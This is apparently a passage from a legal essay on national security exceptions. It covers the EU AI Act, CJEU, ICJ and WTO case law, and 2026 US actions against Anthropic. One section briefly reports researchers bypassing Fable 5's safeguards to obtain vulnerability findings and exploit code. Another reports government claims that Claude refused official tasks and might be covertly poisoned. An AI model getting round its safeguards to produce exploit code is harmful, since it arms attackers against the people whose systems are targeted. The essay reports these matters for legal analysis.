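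As the Court of Justice's press release on the Slovenian case (2021) explains, the judges read this as excluding certain activities and not the armed forces as a whole. Administration, maintenance, repair and health services normally stay inside the rules unless they are part of a military operation or the immediate preparation for one. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021) reproduces the four situations in which a soldier's security work falls outside:

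- during training or an actual operation;
- if the work is too particular for a staff rota;
- in exceptional events where following every rule would endanger the community;
- where having to plan working time would inevitably harm real military operations.

Each side can use the case in a dispute about AI. A critic of the exclusion would point out that the Court looked at what the soldier was doing, not only at his status as a soldier, so an army that used AI to plan shifts at a military hospital might have to explain why that was a military purpose. A government would answer that the Court also relied on Article 4(2) to hold that EU working-time law must not hinder the proper performance of a state's essential functions, and must allow for the threats and international duties that each country faces. On that reading, Article 4(2) can limit how EU law applies.

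### Does Article 2(3) contradict the case law?

In Verfassungsblog, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court can limit the exclusion. The Court has long read security derogations strictly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it confined the national security exclusion to the state's own acts and held that EU law still applies when the state involves private companies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act doesn't make that distinction, because it applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's case law is part of EU primary law, the treaties and general principles that rank above ordinary legislation. If so, the case law overrides the AI Act, and a future ruling could narrow the exclusion to match it.

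She is right that the Act departs from the distinction the Court drew, but it is harder to show that lawmakers had no right to do so. *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International* interpreted the ePrivacy Directive, in cases where member states wanted to escape a law that already applied to them. With the AI Act, the Union's legislature was deciding how far a new law should extend, and nothing in the treaties obliges it to regulate every use of AI. The Court's interpretation of a directive does not bind the legislature when it writes a different law; only the Court's rulings on the treaties and the Charter do.

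An older case helps the defenders of Article 2(3). In 2006 the Court held that the data protection directive of the time did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger records to the American authorities, even though airlines are private companies. The Court reached a different result in *La Quadrature du Net*, explaining that the older directive had excluded security processing in general terms, whoever did it. The Court therefore based the distinction on wording, and the wording of Article 2(3) is about as explicit as it could be.

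Vogiatzoglou's conclusion would be easier to defend under the Charter. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the Court struck down an exemption in an EU equality law. The law required insurers to charge men and women the same, but the exemption let states keep departing from that rule with no end date. The Court accepted that lawmakers may choose when to act, but said that once they do, they must pursue their aim coherently. A challenger could argue that a law meant to protect fundamental rights from AI cannot coherently leave out the uses that threaten those rights most.

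That argument is worth considering, but it would probably fail. Article 4(2) reserves national security for the member states, and no treaty article does the same for insurance. Striking down the whole exclusion would also put intelligence services' own systems under the Act, which goes well beyond anything the Court decided in 2020. Removing only the protection for private companies would be closer to the case law, but judges would have to remove words that the legislature chose deliberately.

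The Court is much more likely to read the exclusion narrowly, and the text leaves room for that. The Court could apply its own definition of national security instead of accepting each government's, and it could take "exclusively" literally. It could also apply the principle from *ZZ* that security claims are not presumed true, so a company or ministry relying on Article 2(3) would have to produce evidence of the system's purpose.

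### What still binds an excluded system

A system outside the AI Act can still be subject to other EU law, and Vogiatzoglou stresses data protection law. In her view, if a private company originally collected the personal data, an AI system that uses the data has to comply with EU data protection law and the Charter, even when an intelligence service operates the system.

The Court's rulings support a more modest claim. EU law governs what the company does, including whether it may keep the data and hand it over. Once the service lawfully has the data, its own analysis for national security looks like the state activity that the GDPR excludes. EU law might therefore stop a service from getting a set of phone records, but it probably would not set an accuracy standard for the service's software.

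The position of private contractors is less certain. The Court describes the GDPR's exclusion as covering processing by state authorities, so a company that analyses personal data for an intelligence service may remain under the GDPR even though Article 2(3) exempts it from the AI Act. The British tribunal in the Clearview case reached a similar result about a company with government clients.

National constitutions apply whether or not EU law does, and some impose strict requirements. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the constitution protects even foreigners abroad from surveillance by the BND, the German foreign intelligence service, and required independent oversight. But constitutional protection varies widely between countries, as does the willingness of national courts to apply it. The European Convention on Human Rights sets a common minimum through the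 Strasbourg court's requirements on authorisation, supervision and review.

### An AI tool that runs on telecoms data

Suppose a domestic intelligence service in an EU country buys an AI tool that looks for patterns of calls and movements resembling those of past attackers. A private company makes the tool and sells it only to intelligence services. The AI Act does not cover the sale or the use. But if the company trained the tool on real people's phone records, it needed a legal basis under data protection law, because the training was the company's own data processing.

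The rest depends on how the service gets its data. If it taps cables itself, EU data law does not apply, and the service must comply only with its country's constitution and surveillance law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

*Privacy International* forbids the service from ordering phone companies to send over all their customers' records every night. The service could lawfully own the tool, but it could not lawfully obtain the records to use with it unless it narrowed the request to particular people or groups and gave reasons for choosing them.

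The service might instead ask the phone companies to run the tool on their own networks and report only the matches. The French black boxes worked in roughly this way, and the Court permitted them under conditions in *La Quadrature du Net*. The country must face a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, and a court or independent body must be able to check that it does. The criteria the software uses must be specific and reliable, and must not be based only on sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin. A person must re-examine every match before anyone takes action against the individual.

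The Court drew up those conditions with fairly simple programs in mind. A modern model may have no criteria that anyone can write down. In a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their screening criteria without human intervention or review. It also worried that people could not challenge a match if nobody could explain why the program had made it. That judgment interpreted a different law, but a challenger would certainly cite it. A model that stopped learning before the phone companies installed it would avoid the first objection but not the second.

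Finally, the service might buy location data from a commercial broker that collects it from phone apps. No law forces the broker to sell, so this case does not fit the Court's distinction neatly. The GDPR applies to the broker's sale, and many such sales would be hard to justify, because few people who install a weather app have agreed to let an intelligence service track their location. But people would have to find out that their data had been sold before they could complain.

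In three of these four variants, EU law controls at least part of the tool's data supply even though the AI Act does not apply. The exclusion mostly removes duties on the tool itself, such as testing and documentation. The condition that criteria must be reliable partly replaces those duties, but only where the phone companies run the tool.

### How a case could reach the Court

Governments and EU institutions had a little over two months from the AI Act's publication in July 2024 to ask the Court to annul part of it. Challenges must now come mainly through a national court, which can refer a question to the Court, or through the Commission, which can sue a member state for breaking the Act.

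The question is most likely to reach the Court through a commercial dispute. A national regulator fines a company over an unlawful system, the company says it made the system exclusively for national security, and the judge hearing the appeal asks the Court what "exclusively" means. A person flagged by an excluded system is much less likely to reach the Court, because intelligence services rarely tell people they have been flagged. Vogiatzoglou regards the Pegasus affair, in which European governments used Israeli spyware against journalists and politicians, as a bad precedent for how broadly states may invoke national security to avoid EU scrutiny.

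In December 2024, she treated a case on Article 2(3) as still to come. No judgment on it appears to have been reported since. A pending case is harder to rule out, because references from national courts often attract little notice and usually take more than a year to decide. There has also been little to dispute so far, because the Act's enforcement rules took effect only in August 2026 and, until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a company that sells face recognition or similar tools gains relatively little by claiming to be outside the Act.

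## How do the International Court of Justice and trade panels test a security claim?

Some treaty security clauses cover measures "necessary" to protect a state's essential security interests, while self-judging clauses cover action that the state itself "considers necessary". This wording largely determines how closely a tribunal will examine a government's claim.

### When the treaty only says "necessary"

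The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, dealt with the first wording in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States was arming rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government, and in May 1985 President Reagan banned trade with the country. A 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries made an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

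The judges compared this clause with the one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action a party "considers" necessary. Because the friendship treaty did not use that word, they held that necessity was not purely a matter for the United States to judge. Reagan had declared Nicaragua's policies an extraordinary threat to national security, but his government had been criticising the same policies for four years, and the Court had no evidence of how they had become a threat to essential security by May 1985. The judges concluded that the exception covered neither the embargo nor the mining of Nicaragua's harbours.

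*Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned a similar clause in a treaty with Iran. The US Navy had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged a warship. The United States said Iran used the platforms to help attack shipping, and asked for some discretion in judging what its security required. The Court refused, because the rule that force in self-defence must be necessary is strict and objective. It found telling evidence in American conduct: Washington had complained to Iran about mines and attacks on ships but apparently never about the platforms, and the Navy had hit one of them as a "target of opportunity". (Iran still got no compensation, because the platforms were not supplying any trade between the two countries at the time.)

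That strictness came partly from the law on the use of force, so it may not carry over to an export ban or a data order. In a 2023 case about Iranian assets, which involved no use of force, the Court was willing to give the United States some discretion under the same clause but would not accept bare assertions.

### When the state is the judge

The ICJ addressed the more generous wording in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). Djibouti had asked France for the file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. A treaty on criminal cooperation allowed a state to refuse such a request if it "considers" that complying is likely to harm its security or other essential interests. A French investigating judge refused because intelligence documents appeared throughout the file.

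The Court accepted that France had very considerable discretion, but said that France had to use it in good faith. It found that the investigating judge's reasons fell within the clause. France lost on a smaller point, because the treaty also required reasons for any refusal and the letter that Djibouti received gave none. Citing the clause alone would not have been enough, but a brief explanation would have been. The Court thought the requirement mattered because reasons let the refusing state show its good faith and let the other side see whether a narrower request might succeed.

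Djibouti never got the file, and France's only penalty was the Court's finding against it. Still, the case shows the minimum a tribunal is likely to require under a self-judging clause. An AI agency that refused to share evaluation results with a treaty partner would have to briefly explain why, even if no court could question its reasons.

The ICJ applied a more searching test in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The whaling convention lets a government license the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Japan argued that its Antarctic programme was research. The court held that Japan's own view of the purpose could not settle the matter, and asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

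The judges compared the programme's aims with what Japan did, without deciding whether the science was good or the aims worthwhile. The plan called for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, because Japan said the research needed samples of that size. In seven seasons Japan took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, yet it did not change the plan. It had also hardly studied whether non-lethal methods could do the same job. The Court voted 12 to 4 that the programme was not for purposes of scientific research.

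The method would suit an AI programme well, although this was not a security case and a government would object to anyone treating it as one. If an intelligence service says it scans travellers' messages to find a particular kind of plot, a court could compare that aim with whose messages the service scans and how long it keeps the results, without deciding how dangerous the plotters are.

### The trade panel's method

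The most detailed method for testing a self-judging clause comes from a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel report, *Russia* (2019). Russia had stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From January 2016 they had to detour through Belarus and carry seals and registration cards, and from July Russia banned many of the goods altogether. Russia defended the restrictions under the GATT's security clause and argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, calls the report the first by a WTO panel or appeal body to discuss the clause.

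The clause protects action that a state considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms traffic and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Russia read "which it considers" as applying to the whole clause, including this list. The panel disagreed because the list is meant to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state alone decided whether its action qualified. On Russia's reading, a country's trade obligations would last only as long as it wished. The panel therefore left some questions to the state and decided others itself.

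| Question | Who decides | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Yes, from 2014 |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The state, in good faith | Border security, explained just clearly enough |
| Could the measures plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, applying a low threshold | Yes |
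| Were the measures necessary? | The state | Not reviewed |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify, however serious. According to the panel, the American negotiators who proposed the wording in the 1940s had in mind the years from 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but already needed to protect itself.

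Under this method, good faith means that a state may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its promises, and that it must describe the security interest well enough to show that it is real. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the description must be. The measures must then pass a plausibility check, which they fail if they are so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state adopted them to protect that interest.

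To avoid disclosing information, Russia's lawyers described the emergency as a "hypothetical" involving unrest in a neighbouring country and loss of control over a border, then pointed to a Ukrainian trade document that mentioned Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" and accepted it because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as armed conflict and because the measures applied at the border between Russia and Ukraine.

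Ukraine said the real motive was revenge for its trade deal with the European Union. The panel agreed that the 2016 measures were a direct response to the deal, but did not think this was the full explanation, since Ukraine's choice of the EU over Russia's own trade bloc was closely connected to the crisis. *Separating the Political from the Economic* argues that Russia's economic motives were obvious and cast doubt on the plausibility of the measures. The criticism is reasonable, but a plausibility test will nearly always miss mixed motives, because a state with both a good reason and a bad one can pass by giving the good one.

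The panel also declined to consider who was responsible for the emergency, so Russia could rely on a crisis that followed its own annexation of Crimea. The general law on state responsibility is stricter and does not let a state plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. Under the panel's approach, a government that started a confrontation over AI could use it to justify restrictions on AI.

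### Saudi Arabia and the United States

Saudi Arabia's case best illustrates what the plausibility check can do, because it won half the case and lost the other half under the same method. In June 2017 it cut all ties with Qatar. A pirate service called beoutQ then began rebroadcasting sports channels belonging to beIN, a Qatari company. Saudi rules in effect prevented beIN from hiring lawyers to sue in Saudi courts, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security clause in the same terms.

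The panel found in June 2020 that the break in relations was an emergency. It accepted that keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But it found no connection between that policy and letting pirates go unpunished, especially as the piracy also hurt sports bodies and broadcasters from other countries. According to the WTO report, Saudi Arabia said it prosecutes when it has enough evidence. Saudi Gazette presented the outcome as acceptance of the country's security defence, with a single finding on criminal proceedings that had become moot.

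The United States lost at the first step in four cases over its metal tariffs. In 2018 President Trump imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security by weakening domestic industry. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. In WTO (2022), the panel on China's complaint did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations, so the clause did not excuse the breaches. A worldwide glut of steel was a real problem, but it was not comparable in gravity to war. The other three panels reached the same conclusion, and Third World Network reports that all four recommended that the United States bring its duties into line with the rules.

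Later that month another panel considered an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must be labelled "China", which the United States had adopted after Beijing tightened its control over the territory. The panel accepted that the United States and other governments were seriously concerned, but it required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations and did not find one, partly because trade and most other dealings had continued. This standard is harder to meet than "heightened tension" in the Russian case. It would matter a great deal to a government that restricted AI exports because of general rivalry with China while still trading with it on an enormous scale.

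The United States rejects the whole method. It maintains that "which it considers" covers every element of the clause, so a panel can only note that a state has invoked it. It also argues more narrowly, in the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* of its case against Norway, that the words "taken in time of" describe the action, not the security interests. If so, the action need only coincide with an emergency, and the interests it protects need not arise from that emergency.

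No appeal has settled the disagreement. The WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020, because the United States blocks appointments, and a panel report under appeal has no binding effect until the appeal ends. When Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) noted that no judges were available to hear the appeal. Qatar and Saudi Arabia restored relations and dropped the dispute in 2022. The United States appealed all five reports in January 2023, and those appeals are still pending. Members adopted the Russian report, which neither side appealed, so it is the only one of the seven with formal standing.

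No panel appears to have ruled on the clause since then. In 2025 the United States raised its steel and aluminium duties to 50 per cent for most countries, and it answered new complaints about its tariffs by saying that the WTO cannot review national security. It repeated this in a paper on WTO reform that December. China's 2022 complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, the closest any WTO case has come to frontier AI, never reached a panel.

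### One cancelled contract, two treaties

Two arbitrations over the same Indian decision allow a nearly controlled comparison of treaty wording. In 2005 the commercial arm of India's space agency agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, a company planning multimedia services for mobile phones. In February 2011 a cabinet committee cancelled the deal, saying India needed the radio spectrum for its armed forces, but also for railways and other public services. Devas's Mauritian investors and Deutsche Telekom of Germany, which also held a stake, brought claims against India under different investment treaties.

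India's treaty with Mauritius protected action "directed to the protection of" essential security interests. The tribunal examined India's aim but did not require it to prove that cancellation was the only way to achieve it. In 2016 a majority accepted the defence for the part of the spectrum set aside for military and paramilitary use, which it put at 60 per cent, and rejected it for the rest.

The German treaty allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary". In 2017 the tribunal in that case asked whether the cancellation was objectively required, and whether India had reasonable alternatives that conflicted less with its treaty duties. It rejected the security defence entirely. India owed compensation in both cases, but only the first tribunal reduced its liability on security grounds.

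The tribunals differed in their members as well as their treaties' wording, and one arbitrator in the Mauritian case dissented because he thought his colleagues too ready to accept India's claim. Two tribunals with identical treaties might also have reached different results. But each tribunal tied its test closely to its treaty's wording, so anyone drafting a treaty on AI has good reason to spend time on the difference between "directed to", "necessary" and "considers necessary".

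### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

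Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's review, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

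Accounts of the government's reasons differ slightly. A Bloomberg report in News Times says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. A Reuters report in Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a legal category of risk but gave no facts, which matches the complaint in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details.

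It later emerged that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it named the models it used.

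On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited the company with "significant progress". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had also promised to watch for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

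The directive's basis in American law was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised industry three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only a model's answers and never its weights, the numbers that make it work. The government's best reply is that a rival can use those answers for distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of them. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

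The procedure also drew objections. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter from Congress asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

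### Trying the panel's steps on the directive

No international tribunal has ruled on the directive, and none is likely to now. Suppose Canada had complained under the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services, whose security clause has nearly the same structure as the GATT's.

Canada would first need to show a breach, which would be difficult because the agreement mainly protects foreign suppliers, not foreign customers of an American company. Its best example might be a Toronto software firm that builds its product on Fable and sells that product in the United States. The order denied the firm access to Fable while allowing its American competitors to use it, although in practice they lost access too because Anthropic shut the models down for everybody. The panel in the Russian case considered the security clause before looking for a breach, so this exercise can also start with the clause.

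The hardest question for the United States would be whether there was an emergency. Rivalry with China over AI would probably fail under the Hong Kong labelling report, because relations had not come close to breaking down. The United States would have a stronger case if it relied on a war. It had gone to war with Iran in February, and Lutnick's letter named Russia, whose invasion of Ukraine is about as clear an emergency as the clause could require. A panel would have to check the state of each conflict on 12 June. The American reading of "taken in time of" would require nothing more, but under the panel's reading the United States would also have to link its security interests to the war it relied on.

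The United States could probably do that. Keeping hostile military intelligence services away from a tool that finds and exploits software flaws is an essential security interest on any sensible definition. The letter described that interest in little detail, but France's mistake in the Djibouti case was to give no explanation, and the United States could tell a panel more than it told Anthropic. It would have to give a fuller explanation the less the emergency resembled war.

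Canada would then argue that the directive was implausible as a security measure. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a specific group of countries, yet the directive applied to a Canadian lawyer in Toronto and a French engineer at Anthropic's office. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The directive was much too broad, but it was still related to its aim, because someone in an allied country can pass on access. A panel that asks only whether a measure is "not implausible" would probably let it through. Saudi Arabia's decision on piracy failed that test because it had no link to the emergency.

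The remaining test is good faith. Canada could point to the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and argue that the order was punishment. The quick settlement might show that officials used a shutdown to extract promises, but the promises were about security, and Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On the public evidence, Canada would have trouble proving bad faith.

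So the United States would have a fair chance of winning if a panel accepted one of the wars as the relevant emergency, and would very likely lose if it relied on competition with China. The panel would not examine whether the United States needed to shut out every foreigner, because the clause leaves necessity to the state.

Under a treaty that used only the word "necessary", that question would decide the case, and the United States would struggle to defend the order. A tribunal like the one in Deutsche Telekom's case would ask whether there were alternatives. The government could have limited the order to the countries it was worried about, or given Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw, which is roughly how the episode ended. The test from the whaling case would also be hard to meet, because the order's reach did not match its stated aim. The government would answer that it could not know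 on 12 June how serious the flaw was, and that waiting might have let an adversary use it. That argument is reasonable for an order lasting a few days, but weaker for the second week.

### Do governments obey?

Many people doubt that these rulings matter, because powerful states ignore the ones they dislike. They have a strong case. The United States withdrew from the Nicaragua proceedings, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation. It kept its steel duties after losing four WTO cases and later doubled them. Any government can ignore a WTO panel's ruling without formally defying it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The appeal also stops the winner from getting the WTO's permission to retaliate.

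Some other rulings have had more effect. Japan stopped its Antarctic programme after the whaling judgment, though it began a smaller one the following year and left the whaling convention in 2019 to hunt commercially in its own waters. Investors can enforce arbitration awards against a state's property abroad, and Deutsche Telekom has won court rulings in Singapore allowing it to seek enforcement against India there. The EU, China, Japan and other WTO members, but not the United States, have agreed to a substitute appeal system among themselves, so a security dispute over AI between two of them could end in a binding decision.

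Delay is a problem even when a government complies with rulings. The Russian case took two and a half years from complaint to report, while the directive lasted 18 days, so no international ruling could have come in time to help Anthropic or its customers. Trade rulings also usually require a state to change its future conduct, not to compensate anyone for past harm.

The tests are therefore more useful to legislators and national judges, who can act sooner. A legislator can write the panel's questions into an export control law, requiring officials to name the emergency and explain how an order relates to it, either before the order takes effect or within days afterward. A national judge can ask the same questions and can suspend an order while the case continues, as American courts showed in Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

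## How did US courts treat security claims against an AI company?

Two American courts reached opposite results within a month on whether national security justified the government's treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. A judge in San Francisco found the label illegal in August 2026. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a second version issued under a different statute.

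### Two limits and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, the terms for military use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

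In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", a term that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made standard for AI contracts the following January. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

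Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

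Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

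### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and because Congress sent challenges under them to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military networks through a global supply chain. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do these things, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Both laws require the official to find in writing that the measure is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The 2018 law also gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent security interest requires immediate action.

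Section 3252 bars court review of some actions "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this bar might cover only decisions to withhold information, and in any case could not protect actions beyond what the statute allows. Judge Lin reviewed the designation in full. Challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The courts disagreed early. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private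 company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth's announcement.

### San Francisco: the stated reason fails

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before use. The government did not rebut any of this evidence.

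The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version of Claude. Many suppliers could try that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the government no longer trusted Anthropic, which Michael had attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

That phrase was important evidence of retaliation. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway, and Lin found that it had not. The same limits had been in force for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, and no one mentioned one until after the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever its contract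 said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, yet Hegseth had offered signing as the way to avoid the designation.

Lin held that constitutional due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government acted. A reply could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models.

She read "adversary" and the surrounding words in the statute as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order that defence contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

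Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but wrote that even "maximum deference" could not supply a basis for suspecting sabotage. She compared the official reason with what officials did. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and then went on negotiating with a company he had just called hostile. In April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. She concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext. (Anthropic did lose its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.)

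### Washington: the Pentagon's judgment stands

The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk covered by the 2018 law.

Katsas started from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of values and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked more than once. A recent dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On this view, the risk lies in what Anthropic trains into the model before delivery, so it matters little that the company cannot access the model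 afterwards.

The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given the company a fair chance to object afterwards. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, she had told the lawyers that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas and Rao's questions at that hearing focused on whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's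 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | President's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
| Main evidence | Michael's memorandum, officials' posts and emails, technical testimony | Restrictions trained into Claude, refused tasks, dispute over a live operation |
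| Source of the risk | An "adversary" acting covertly | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Due before the decision | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Deference | Judge tested the official reason against the record | Majority accepted the Pentagon's assessment as amply supported |

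### How much the statutes explain

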